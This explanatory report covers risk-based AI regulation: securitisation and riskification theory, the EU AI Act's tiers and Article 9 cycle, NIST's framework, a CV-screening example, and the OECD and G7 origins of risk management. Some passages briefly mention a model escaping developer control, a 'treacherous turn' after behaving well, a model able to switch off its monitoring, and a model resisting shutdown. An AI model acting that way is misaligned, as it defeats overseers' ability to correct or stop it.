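# Risk-based regulation and the riskification of AI in international agreements

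## What does it mean to treat AI as a risk rather than a threat?

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for riskier activities. A food authority that works this way inspects a slaughterhouse more often than a bakery. Most recent international texts on artificial intelligence follow the same approach. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places AI systems in tiers, each with its own duties, and the codes, declarations and treaties of other bodies share a vocabulary of assessment, mitigation and audit. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts from the EU, the United States and China and found that all three use terms such as "safety" and "risk" but attach them to very different rules.

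*Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023), a law professor's survey of American and European proposals, argues that "constructing AI harms as risks is a choice with consequences." Lawmakers could also have treated the same harms as wrongs for courts to compensate, or as dangers to prohibit. Scholars of international security call one version of this choice riskification, which they define against the older concept of securitisation.

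### Securitisation

The older concept comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. In the 1990s, many of their colleagues wanted to extend "security" beyond military defence to poverty, human rights and the environment. Buzan and Wæver feared that using the word in those fields would bring emergency habits into them. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), their 1998 book with Jaap de Wilde therefore examined how people come to see something as a matter of survival, rather than security issues themselves. For example, traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorism, yet since September 2001 governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

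Securitisation means presenting an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures outside normal politics. It begins with a speech act, the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of an utterance that performs an action, as "I do" does at a wedding. Someone with authority, such as a minister, declares that something with a claim to survival, called the referent object, faces destruction. The referent object is often the state, but it can be an economy, a national identity or the climate. An audience must accept the claim before the speaker has licence to take measures that ordinary rules would forbid. If the audience refuses, the speaker has made only a "securitising move", as E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* explains.

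It is less clear how much must follow from the audience's acceptance. Stritzel (2007) quotes a definition by Buzan and Wæver in which success serves "to enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures". On that wording, the audience must be ready to hear the call, but the measures may never be taken. Careful readers can therefore disagree about whether anyone has securitised AI.

The exceptional measures on AI that do exist often target something other than the technology. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies the theory to rivalry between the United States and China, citing American controls on semiconductor exports and restrictions on Chinese investment in AI. Here the referent object is the nation and the threat is a competitor. A government that sees the matter this way has a reason to build AI faster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the security framing as a nearly irresistible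 argument against regulation, and cites companies' submissions to the US government on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, argued that "technological dynamism and open markets" best served national security. Whether calling AI a security matter leads to caution therefore depends a great deal on who or what the speaker says is in danger, and from whom.

### Riskification

Members of the Copenhagen School generally preferred to move issues out of emergency politics and back into ordinary debate, but some critics replied that climate change is dire enough to justify emergency politics. Olaf Corry also used climate change as his test case in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012). He was answering writers who held that risk had become the new security. They claimed that governments were making exceptional measures permanent and extending them to dangers that were merely possible. Corry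 argued that the politics of risk is a separate kind of speech act, with "its own advantages and dangers", rather than a diluted form of securitisation.

A threat is a direct cause of harm, whereas a risk, for Corry, concerns the conditions that make harm possible, which he also calls constitutive causes. In a forest fire, for example, the arsonist is a direct cause. Dry undergrowth and a missing firebreak are conditions under which any spark is enough to start a fire.

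Riskification presents an issue as a set of conditions that make harm possible, to be governed by long-term precaution and management. In the case of forest fires, the police can end the threat from an arsonist by catching him, but a forester has to clear the undergrowth every year. Riskification therefore leads to what Corry, quoted in Morsut and Engen's *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* (2023), calls "programmes for permanent changes aimed at reducing vulnerability and boosting governance-capacity". It also changes the role of the referent object, which in this example is the forest. Under securitisation the state defends the referent object against something outside it, whereas under riskification, as Lingevičius reads Corry in *Fortifying Digital Europe* (2025), policy sets out to alter the referent object itself, in this case by making the forest less flammable.

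Loss of control over an AI model can be framed as either a threat or a risk. It occurs when a model acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can no longer correct it or shut it down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes among the risks of misalignment a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. It lists race dynamics, indifference and unpredictability under a separate heading. The treacherous model fits Corry's idea of a threat, while racing and indifference among developers fit his idea of a condition.

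| | Loss of control as a threat (securitisation) | Loss of control as a risk (riskification) |
|---|---|---|
| Object of fear | A direct cause: a model that escapes its developer | Conditions that make escape possible: weak monitoring, thin testing, developers in a race |
| Object of protection | Human survival, against an adversary | Human survival, through changes to vulnerable laboratories, regulators and networks |
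| Response | Exceptional measures, such as an emergency halt to all large training runs | A governance programme of tests, audits, access limits and incident reports |
| Duration | Until the emergency ends | Indefinite, with regular review |

Riskification is a claim about where to intervene, not about how likely or severe the harm is. Someone who thinks loss of control is probable and would be fatal could still prefer the right-hand column of the table, because they think halting one model would leave the race and the inadequate testing in place.

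Lingevičius applied riskification to the EU's AI policy, using strategy documents and interviews. He chose the concept because AI is still emerging and its uses are hard to foresee, so a theory built around immediate threats fits it poorly. In his analysis, the policy aims to protect fundamental rights, the democratic political system and safety, and its governance programme consists of regulation, assessments and human oversight. He added a fourth element, international engagement, to Corry's scheme because Corry leaves it unclear whether a risk lies inside or outside the political community that governs it.

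### Do the two framings stay apart?

In practice, political speech mixes the language of threat with the language of risk. The best-known warning about AI, which the Center for AI Safety published in 2023 and *Affirmative safety* (2024) quotes, begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Extinction belongs to the language of existential threat, while mitigation and priority-setting belong to risk management. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also warned of an "existential threat" from AI. He urged world leaders to respond with a governance model.

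Some scholars consider this mixture normal. Methmann and Rothe (2012), in *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, ask why speakers in climate politics invoke apocalypse while governments respond with piecemeal, technocratic measures. They argue that the image of catastrophe gives these routine measures their authority, so the logic of security and the logic of risk depend on each other. If they are right, and if AI resembles climate in this respect, warnings of extinction may end up justifying audits and paperwork.

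Guo and Zhang offer some evidence on AI itself by mapping which terms occur within fifteen words of each other in policy texts. In the EU's texts, "high risk" had the most connections. The most influential terms, by a measure that gives weight to well-connected neighbours, were procedural ones such as "conformity assessment", the check a product must pass before sale. Guo and Zhang interpret this pattern as a sign that institutions have translated a threat into routine. The finding about vocabulary is believable, but the interpretation is harder to accept because their sources include the AI Act, and a product law will be full of procedure whatever fears came before it. They also use "securitisation" for any rise of AI to the top of the political agenda, which the Copenhagen School would call politicisation.

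Some cases are borderline. Morsut and Engen use the lockdowns and compulsory masks of the COVID-19 pandemic to illustrate riskification, because authorities explained the measures openly and the public saw them as legitimate. A follower of Buzan and Wæver could equally call a lockdown an exceptional measure that an audience accepted. Aanonsen and Knudsen's *Riskification and the production of threat* describes governing risk as the default mode of security work in cybersecurity and counter-terrorism, which makes the line between risk and threat hard to draw.

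Corry separates the two concepts partly for precision. If every precaution counts as securitisation, the word no longer identifies the cases in which a government steps outside its own rules. He also thought a separate account of risk would help show what logic "normal" politics follows when nobody has declared an emergency. The critics have shown that the two framings appear in the same speeches and may reinforce each other, but the framings can still be different. Methmann and Rothe need the distinction to describe the connection, and anyone who complains that AI policy has slid from one framing to the other relies on the same distinction.

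### Restraint, and the texts that could require it

The complaint is about restraint, which here means a decision to slow, withhold, stop or ban the development or release of an AI system. Releasing a system with safeguards does not count. Suppose a developer finds in testing that its new model can switch off its monitoring software. If the developer adds a second monitor and releases the model on schedule, it has managed a risk but has not shown restraint.

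- **Slow:** the company postpones the release, or the next training run, to make time for more tests.
- **Withhold:** it finishes the model but keeps it from the public, or lets only selected users have it.
- **Stop:** it ends work on the model, for good or for a time. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked in 2023 for a stop of at least six months on training the most powerful systems.
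- **Ban:** a public authority prohibits such models, or some use of them, for everyone. When the prohibition holds whatever the benefits, people often call it a red line.

A company can do any of the first three alone and reverse its decision the next week. Only a ban requires public authority, though a government can also order a delay or a stop. The lower end of the scale overlaps with ordinary safety work, because every test takes time. A duty to test counts as restraint only if a bad result can hold the system back.

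The legal form of a text matters as much as its wording. A binding law such as the AI Act puts duties directly on companies and backs them with fines. A treaty, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, binds the states that ratify it and normally reaches companies through national law. Voluntary codes, such as the G7's 2023 code for AI developers, set out practices that companies may adopt or ignore. Pledges are promises that companies make themselves, as several developers did at the 2024 Seoul summit. Political declarations, like the one governments signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, record a shared intention but create no legal duty. An instruction to "assess and mitigate risks" can appear in all five. When a declaration fails to restrain anyone, the cause may therefore be its legal form more than its language of risk.

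### The charge and the reply

One objection to the language of risk is that it makes catastrophic danger from AI look like routine compliance, and so weakens calls for restraint. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that existing rules deal piecemeal with discrete matters such as privacy, consumer safety and discrimination, and leave AI as an existential threat unaddressed. Kaminski's work suggests why the language of risk might weaken restraint. People try to avoid a danger altogether, she writes, whereas "risk is something that we undertake in the name of benefits". Regulation that begins from risk therefore tends to assume that the technology will be used, and looks for ways to fix it. She calls this "techno-correctionist", a term from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. The approach also works best on measurable harms, and it can present a political decision as a technical one. Kaminski's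 main examples are self-driving cars, recruitment software and health care, but her argument plausibly extends to catastrophe, since the harm from a catastrophe that has never happened is very hard to measure.

The opposite view is that societies restrain dangerous technologies by managing risk. Kaminski herself gives two good examples. American regulators ban medicines and nuclear reactors by default, and permit general use only once they judge the product safe enough. *Affirmative safety* extends the point to high-risk industries with mature risk management, where developers have to show that their activities keep risk below an acceptable level. A firm that cannot show this has to wait, perhaps indefinitely, and the government does not need to declare an emergency to stop it.

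Part of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "risk". Corry's riskification promotes precaution. But many of the legal scholars Kaminski discusses define risk regulation by contrast with the precautionary principle, under which regulators should prevent serious harm even while the science is uncertain. These scholars treat uncertainty as a reason to hold off on a ban, whereas under the precautionary principle it can be a reason to impose one. Kaminski places most AI rules nearer the permissive end. So we can learn little from the word "risk" in a text until we know what happens by default and who carries the burden of proof.

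We also need to know who decides what level of risk is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) write that the first risk analyses of the Cold War set socially accepted risk thresholds for nuclear systems, and that engineers still judge safety-critical systems against them. Governments have not agreed on such thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have set their own tolerances instead, and they partly blame talk of an arms race and of "existential" risks. On their account, the language of threat has helped loosen the standard, which is nearly the reverse of the charge that the language of risk loosens it.

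## How do the EU AI Act and the NIST framework handle risk?

Lawmakers do most of the sorting of AI systems by risk under the EU's AI Act, while its American counterpart, the AI Risk Management Framework, leaves the sorting to each organisation. The framework is a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published in January 2023. Both the Act and the framework usually let the company that builds or uses a system judge how much remaining risk is acceptable.

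### The Act's definition and its four tiers

Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The harms covered are those to health, safety or fundamental rights, which include privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) found no method for calculating risk this way in the Act's impact assessment or in later guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Instead, lawmakers weighed the risks of whole categories of AI in advance and wrote the results into the law.

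| Tier | What falls in it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Practices on a list in Article 5, such as most emotion recognition at work | Ban on sale and use |
| High risk | Safety components of certain products, and listed uses such as selecting job applicants | Risk management, testing, documentation, human oversight, conformity assessment |
| Transparency (or "limited") risk | Chatbots and generators of synthetic images or text | Duties to inform users or mark the output |
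| Minimal risk | Everything else | No new duties, only voluntary codes |

Gasiola and colleagues count three risk tiers in the EU AI Act because they do not regard its transparency duties as a separate tier. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which fit poorly into tiers based on use.

### Into the high-risk tier, and out of it

*Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first, based on product law, applies if the system is a product, or the safety component of a product, that falls under an EU safety law in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment before sale. Software in a medical device can qualify.

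The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Only the listed uses count, so a tool that allocates desks in an office is not high-risk merely because it concerns employees.

Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which its provider (in most cases the developer) states in manuals, contracts and advertising. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them. Giving a person the final decision does not change the classification either,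 because the system's purpose stays the same. The classification also does not depend on how well the system works.

Article 6(3) lets a provider take an Annex III system out of the tier if the system meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate files.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing a text.
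- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. It must not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or linking documents.

A system that profiles people, by using personal data to evaluate their performance, reliability or behaviour, always stays in the high-risk tier. The provider decides whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, but it does not need approval before selling it. Authorities can ask to see the reasoning later.

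Gasiola and colleagues treat the four conditions as signs of low risk. They read the provision as requiring a concrete risk assessment without setting general criteria for one. The European Commission treats the conditions as exhaustive and does not separately assess how dangerous the system is. Its draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. If the Commission is right, the formula of probability and severity is not directly used to decide which tier a particular Annex III system belongs in.

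### The risk-management cycle

The provider of a high-risk system has to run a risk-management system, a documented cycle that lasts for the life of the product. *Article 9*, also in the European Commission's edition, sets out four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of foreseeable misuse.
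3. Evaluate any further risks that appear in data gathered after the system goes on sale.
4. Adopt measures against the risks from the first step.

The provider should first try to design risks out of the system, then add controls for any it cannot eliminate. It also gives information and, if appropriate, training to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Before sale, it must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Article 9 contains no figures, so without a standard the provider has to choose the thresholds.

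The residual risk, meaning whatever danger is left, must be "judged to be acceptable" for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The wording does not specify who judges this or by what standard. In practice the provider judges first, because it runs the risk management cycle, and a public authority may disagree later.

Under this duty, a provider that cannot call the residual risk acceptable has not met the requirements and may not lawfully sell the system in the EU. However, paragraph 3 limits the whole article to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce or eliminate. Read literally, it leaves out the risks that nobody knows how to reduce, which are often the best reason for not releasing a system. A court might reject that reading, since it would weaken the test of overall residual risk.

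The last step before sale is the conformity assessment, which in some cases must involve an independent organisation called a notified body. Within Annex III, this requirement currently applies only to biometric systems, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Providers in the other seven areas assess themselves. Manufacturers on the product route can sometimes avoid a notified body too, if the law for their sector lets them rely on harmonised standards. These are technical specifications from European standards organisations, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law.

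### NIST's four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter with the practical steps, divides risk management into four functions, which contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. The framework has no risk tiers and no list of uses.

- Govern concerns the organisation itself, including who answers for AI risks, how staff learn to handle them and how the company retires a system safely.
- Map establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. The organisation should then know enough for a first decision on whether to go ahead.
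- Measure covers testing and monitoring, for example for safety, security, privacy and bias.
- Manage turns the results into decisions. The organisation determines whether development or deployment should proceed, and mitigates, transfers, avoids or accepts each important risk.

An organisation can use all or only some of the NIST framework's subcategories, in whatever order suits it, and NIST does not inspect the result.

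One subcategory of Measure calls for showing that a system's residual risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". To apply it, a company needs to at least describe what it will tolerate. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk tolerance as the readiness to bear risk to achieve one's objectives, and adds that the framework "does not prescribe" it, because acceptable levels depend heavily on context and change over time. NIST says companies should follow any existing law or industry norm, and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance themselves. It concedes that until such questions are resolved, a risk-management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some settings.

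According to the same chapter, if a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, for instance because "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk. Article 9 contains nothing as direct. But the organisation decides for itself whether the risk is unacceptable, and carrying on would not legally breach the framework.

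### A common ancestry

The two schemes are similar partly because they draw on the same older practice. ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, is a general guide to risk management that any organisation can apply. NIST takes its definition of risk management from ISO 31000: "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". Its definition of risk, which it adapts from the same guide, covers good consequences as well as bad ones. The term "residual risk" comes from ISO Guide 73, a related vocabulary.

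The AI Act comes more directly from product-safety law. Gasiola and colleagues trace its definition of risk to a technical tradition that assumes risk can be calculated, and find a similar definition in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance of products. The Act's clause on residual risk uses almost the same words as the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. Product law suits goods with a known manufacturer and purpose, which helps explain why so much in the Act depends on what the provider intends.

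The EU AI Act and the NIST framework offer similar responses to risk. Gasiola and colleagues interpret the Act's bans as avoiding risk, its duties for high-risk systems as reducing it, and its choice to leave minimal-risk systems alone as accepting it. NIST's Manage function lists the same three options and adds transferring risk, for example by buying insurance. But EU lawmakers choose the response for a whole category of systems, while a company that follows NIST chooses for each system and each risk.

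### One tool under both frameworks

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant against a job description and shows recruiters the five with the highest scores. The tool processes 200,000 applications a year.

Under the AI Act, the company first checks the tool's purpose against Annex III, which lists recruitment under employment. In a nearly identical example in its draft guidance, the European Commission classifies a tool that lists the "top 5 candidates" as high-risk, even though recruiters can override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. The company cannot use the exemption for narrow procedural tasks because scoring candidates goes beyond such a task. The tool also evaluates individuals from their personal data, which is profiling and rules out the exemption by itself. The exemption would apply if the company sold a simpler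 version that only organised CVs in a searchable database.

The company then works through Article 9. It identifies the risk that the tool may rank women below equally qualified men because it learned from past hiring. It also foresees misuse by recruiters who never open a CV outside the top five. Before testing, it decides that shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women may differ by at most five percentage points. The first test shows a gap of twelve points, so the company retrains the model and reduces the gap to four. It also warns its customers not to reject applicants on the score alone. It judges the remaining risk acceptable, carries out its own conformity assessment and puts the tool on the market.

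Under the NIST framework, the same company might begin with the Govern function by making one executive responsible for the tool. Under Map, it documents the tool's purpose, consults people who know the effects of automated hiring, and records its risk tolerance, which is again five points. Measure includes a subcategory on fairness and bias, so the company runs the same test and finds the same gap. Under Manage, it could avoid the risk by dropping the scores and selling only the database, but it chooses mitigation. It retrains the model, documents the four-point gap, and proceeds. It also sets up a way for applicants to appeal.

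The two procedures lead to the same product with the same residual risk. But in the EU, an authority could demand the company's documents and dispute its judgement, while an American company could skip the fairness test without violating the framework, which is voluntary. Neither scheme sets the five-point figure. Anti-discrimination law still applies in both places and may well be stricter, but it is separate from the risk framework.

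### What applies now

The EU's high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products under Annex I. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The EU attributed the delay to late standards and guidance, and to member states being slow to set up enforcement authorities. The Commission itself missed the 2 February 2026 deadline in Article 6 for guidelines on classification. It published a draft on 19 May and consulted on it until 23 July.

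The delay gives the company more time to put the CV tool on the EU market before the duties begin. If it does so, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so functions such as convenience or performance optimisation do not count unless their failure would endanger people or property. It moved AI in machinery to the rules for that sector. Providers that use an Article 6(3) exemption must still register their systems, although the form is now simpler.

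In the United States, the 2023 version of the NIST framework remains in use while the agency revises it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice about the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a briefing from March, still listed the revision among the agency's tasks. The instruction concerns the harms the text mentions, not its four functions. It could still affect the CV tool, because the Govern function has a category on diversity, equity and inclusion, and a company looking for reasons to test for bias may find fewer in the next version.

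The NIST framework is voluntary, and Levy and Perl (2026) report in *Bounding the Black Box* that Congress had passed no binding AI law as of early 2026. President Biden's 2023 executive order imposed safety-testing requirements on prominent developers, but the Trump administration revoked it in 2025. Levy and Perl nevertheless call the NIST framework a de facto global reference standard.

### The dispute over fixed tiers

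Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who argues that the Act's categories are predefined and inflexible, and that most providers certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. They also cite Sandra Wachter, who attributes the broad exemptions in Article 6(3) to industry lobbying.

The EU AI Act is only partly inflexible. The Commission has to review Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, every year and can add, change or remove uses without a new law. But it can add uses only within the eight existing areas, a limit that *AI's Risky Business* (Budish, 2021) noted in the original proposal. Regulating a danger outside those areas, such as a model that resists shutdown, would require new legislation or the separate rules for general-purpose models.

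A fixed list also helps limit the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn of, in which companies choose whatever method of measurement puts their system in a lower tier. This is easier when a provider's tier depends on its own estimate of risk than when the law names the use outright. More flexible tiers would therefore make self-certification worse unless they came with more outside scrutiny.

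### The dispute over acceptable risk

Levy and Perl mainly object that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or provides a way to verify that a system meets the standard. They contrast this with aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour of operation. The thresholds in Article 9 do not solve this problem, because a provider that sets its own threshold can choose one it will pass.

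Gasiola and colleagues show that the probability of harm also depends on which event one counts. Suppose the CV tool has a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant because of her sex. Over 200,000 applications in a year, it would reject about 200 people this way. A company could truthfully report the probability of harm as 0.1 percent for each application, or as practically 100 percent for at least one such rejection during the year.

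The way one combines probability with severity matters even more for catastrophic risk. The usual method multiplies the two for each possible harm and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of an event E and s(E) is its severity. A harm of severity 10 with a probability of one in ten contributes 1 to the total, while a harm of severity 100,000 with a probability of one in a million contributes 0.1. If the threshold for regulation were 0.5, the first would be high-risk and the second would fall into the minimal tier, although it is ten thousand times worse. Gasiola and colleagues therefore favour considering severity first, and argue that the Act already does so implicitly, for instance by banning certain practices regardless of how often they cause harm.

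Some probabilities cannot come from experience, such as the chance that someone will use an AI system to build a biological weapon. An analyst who relies only on observed frequencies would assign zero probability to an event that has never happened. Gasiola and colleagues point out that this approach rewards a company for collecting less data.

As a remedy, Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first set the acceptable probability of failure and the conditions under which it applies. A statistical tool would then make many small changes to the system's inputs and estimate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, without access to its inner workings. On small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the tool's estimates came within one percent of exact calculations. The method depends on statistical assumptions that do not hold in every domain, and it does not account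 for deliberate attacks, so it would suit an automatic braking system much better than a general-purpose model that someone is trying to misuse.

Budish argues that quantification offers false certainty, because AI changes quickly and the same system can be harmless in one place and harmful in another. He wants societies to decide what risk is acceptable through political and social deliberation, as he says other sciences have often done with new technologies. Gasiola and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that nobody can price democracy or freedom of expression in euros, but think regulators can still rank harms by severity, much as courts do when they weigh one right against another. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* looks to harmonised standards and further guidance to make the Act's proportional safeguards work. These may be enough for familiar products,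 but the EU postponed the duties because the standards were late.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, whom Levy and Perl also cite, argue that the Act confuses acceptable risk with trustworthiness, which also requires legitimate institutions. This objection would apply even with a precise threshold. For example, an applicant might accept that the CV tool's error rate is low but still object that the tool's sellers decided what rate was acceptable.

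An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a practical defence of the present arrangement. Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum, among others, argue that companies know far more about their systems than governments do, so leaving them to manage the risk is the only realistic strategy. The essay replies that this expertise is necessary but not sufficient, because companies lack independence and tend to fit new duties into their existing routines. This reply seems right about the acceptability of risk in particular. Knowing how a model behaves helps a company estimate the danger, but gives it no special authority to decide how much danger other people should bear. Levy and Perl want acceptable risk defined by a number and Budish wants it settled by deliberation, but none of them would leave the decision to the provider alone.

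## How did risk management enter the OECD, G7, Council of Europe and UN texts?

Governments began writing risk management into international texts on AI in 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act and nearly four before NIST published its framework. The usual account is that risk management spread from the EU to the international texts. When the EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen wrote that "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", as Eunews reported. Levy and Perl see the NIST framework as a global reference standard, which would make the United States a second origin.

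Both claims have some merit, but "risk management" covers several ideas that spread by different routes. The cycle of identifying and treating risks is older than any AI law. Sorting systems into tiers, the common definition of an AI system, and the lists of dangers that developers should test for each have a separate history.

### The texts of 2019

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 member countries, most of them rich democracies. On 22 May 2019, its ministers adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It asks anyone who plays an active part in developing or running an AI system ("AI actors") to apply a "systematic risk management approach" to each phase of the system's life.

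This phrase predates the OECD's two revisions of the text. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI rules, summarises an earlier version that puts the phrase under the principle on robustness, security and safety. In 2024 the OECD moved it to the principle on accountability, so organisations are now accountable for managing risk, which is also a way to make systems safe. The current list of risks includes harmful bias and threats to safety, privacy, labour rights and intellectual property. It does not include loss of control, but a 2024 clause says that people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

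The Recommendation's wording came out of the OECD's earlier work. The organisation already had standards on digital security risk management and responsible business conduct, and it designed the Recommendation to complement them. More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to prepare the principles. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but members are expected to do their best to follow it. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, welcomed a set of principles drawn from it.

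The OECD text does not sort AI systems into risk tiers. Canada had done so a few weeks earlier, in a directive on automated decisions by federal departments that took effect in April 2019. Before a department uses software to help decide who receives a benefit, for example, it must answer a questionnaire about the system. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, based on how serious, lasting and reversible its effects could be. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision, and a system at the highest level also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

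In October 2019 Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body advising the federal government, proposed a pyramid that sorted systems into five levels by their potential for harm. Systems with little potential for harm would need no special rules. At higher levels, the duties grew from transparency to approval before use and then to continuous supervision. The commission wanted the law to ban, wholly or partly, systems at the top level, whose potential for harm it called "untenable". It also urged the EU to adopt a regulation along these lines.

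The European Commission knew of the German pyramid, because it described the five levels in its February 2020 white paper on AI. Its own plan in that paper only separated high-risk uses from all others. The AI Act proposal of April 2021 had a ban at the top and almost no duties at the bottom, much like the German pyramid. The white paper does not prove that officials copied the pyramid. No comparable document connects the Canadian levels to the German pyramid or to the OECD principles.

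### A transatlantic vocabulary

By 2022 the EU was negotiating a law and, in the US, NIST was drafting a voluntary guide. Officials on both sides worried that companies would face two incompatible systems, and they took up the problem in the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum for coordinating EU and US policy. The *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* of 1 December 2022 describes both approaches as risk-based and names the OECD Recommendation as a shared commitment. In it, the two sides promised to work towards common meanings for terms such as risk, harm, risk tolerance and risk threshold.

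The roadmap mentions tools to "map, measure, manage, and govern AI risks". These four verbs are the functions of the NIST framework, so the European Commission had accepted NIST's vocabulary in a joint text while the framework was still a draft. The roadmap also lists the EU's proposed AI Act among the sources for the joint work on terminology.

The same document records that the EU and the United States differed over who should assess risk, whether the law should require a risk-management system at all, and how much to leave to voluntary measures. Those points largely determine how strict a rule is, so the two sides could use all the terms in the roadmap and still impose very different duties.

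*The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023) warned that the council might pre-empt legislators by fixing the meaning of shared terms before they had voted. If officials defined "bias" too narrowly, for example, the definition might leave out kinds of discrimination that EU law covers. According to the EU-U.S. TTC (2023) summary of a public event, officials insisted that each side kept its autonomy and that the council "will not produce standards". The council seems not to have fixed the meaning of "risk", which the AI Act and the NIST framework still define differently.

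NIST also publishes crosswalks, tables that match parts of its framework to parts of other texts. The first, from January 2023, compared the framework's list of characteristics of trustworthy AI with the OECD Recommendation and the proposed AI Act, among others. Later ones covered AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore, and Japan's guidelines for business. A company can use a crosswalk to reuse its paperwork in another country. A crosswalk is weak evidence of borrowing, however, because NIST can match two passages even if neither drafter had read the other's text.

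### The definition of an AI system

The best-documented borrowing is the definition of AI. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition to cover any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In the explanatory report to its AI convention, it says that the drafters drew their definition from the OECD's revision to harmonise terminology worldwide (Council of Europe, 2024).

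In a report to its ministers, the OECD (2024) adds that the AI Act adopted the updated definition too, and that NIST's framework uses an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems. The OECD has an interest in emphasizing its influence, and its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, called the principles "a global reference point for AI policymaking" in an OECD announcement. But the Council of Europe's drafters confirm the part of the account that concerns them. Other texts also influenced the OECD, which changed "real" environments to "physical" ones partly to match other international texts.

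A shared definition of AI determines which software a text covers, but it does not require anyone to manage risk. The definition alone is therefore not enough evidence that the texts' risk management duties came from the same source.

### The Hiroshima Code of Conduct

The G7 is a group of seven large industrial democracies, and the EU also takes part in its meetings. After ChatGPT made generative AI a political subject, Japan used its 2023 presidency to start the Hiroshima AI Process. The leaders recognised "the need to manage risks" in a statement that welcomed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct (G7, 2023). The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) dates the code to 30 October 2023.

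The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary. Its preamble asks developers to follow eleven actions "in line with a risk-based approach" while governments prepare more lasting rules:

1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout development, including before release.
2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them.
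3. Publish what a system can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
6. Secure models against theft, cyberattack and insiders.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks, where this is technically feasible.
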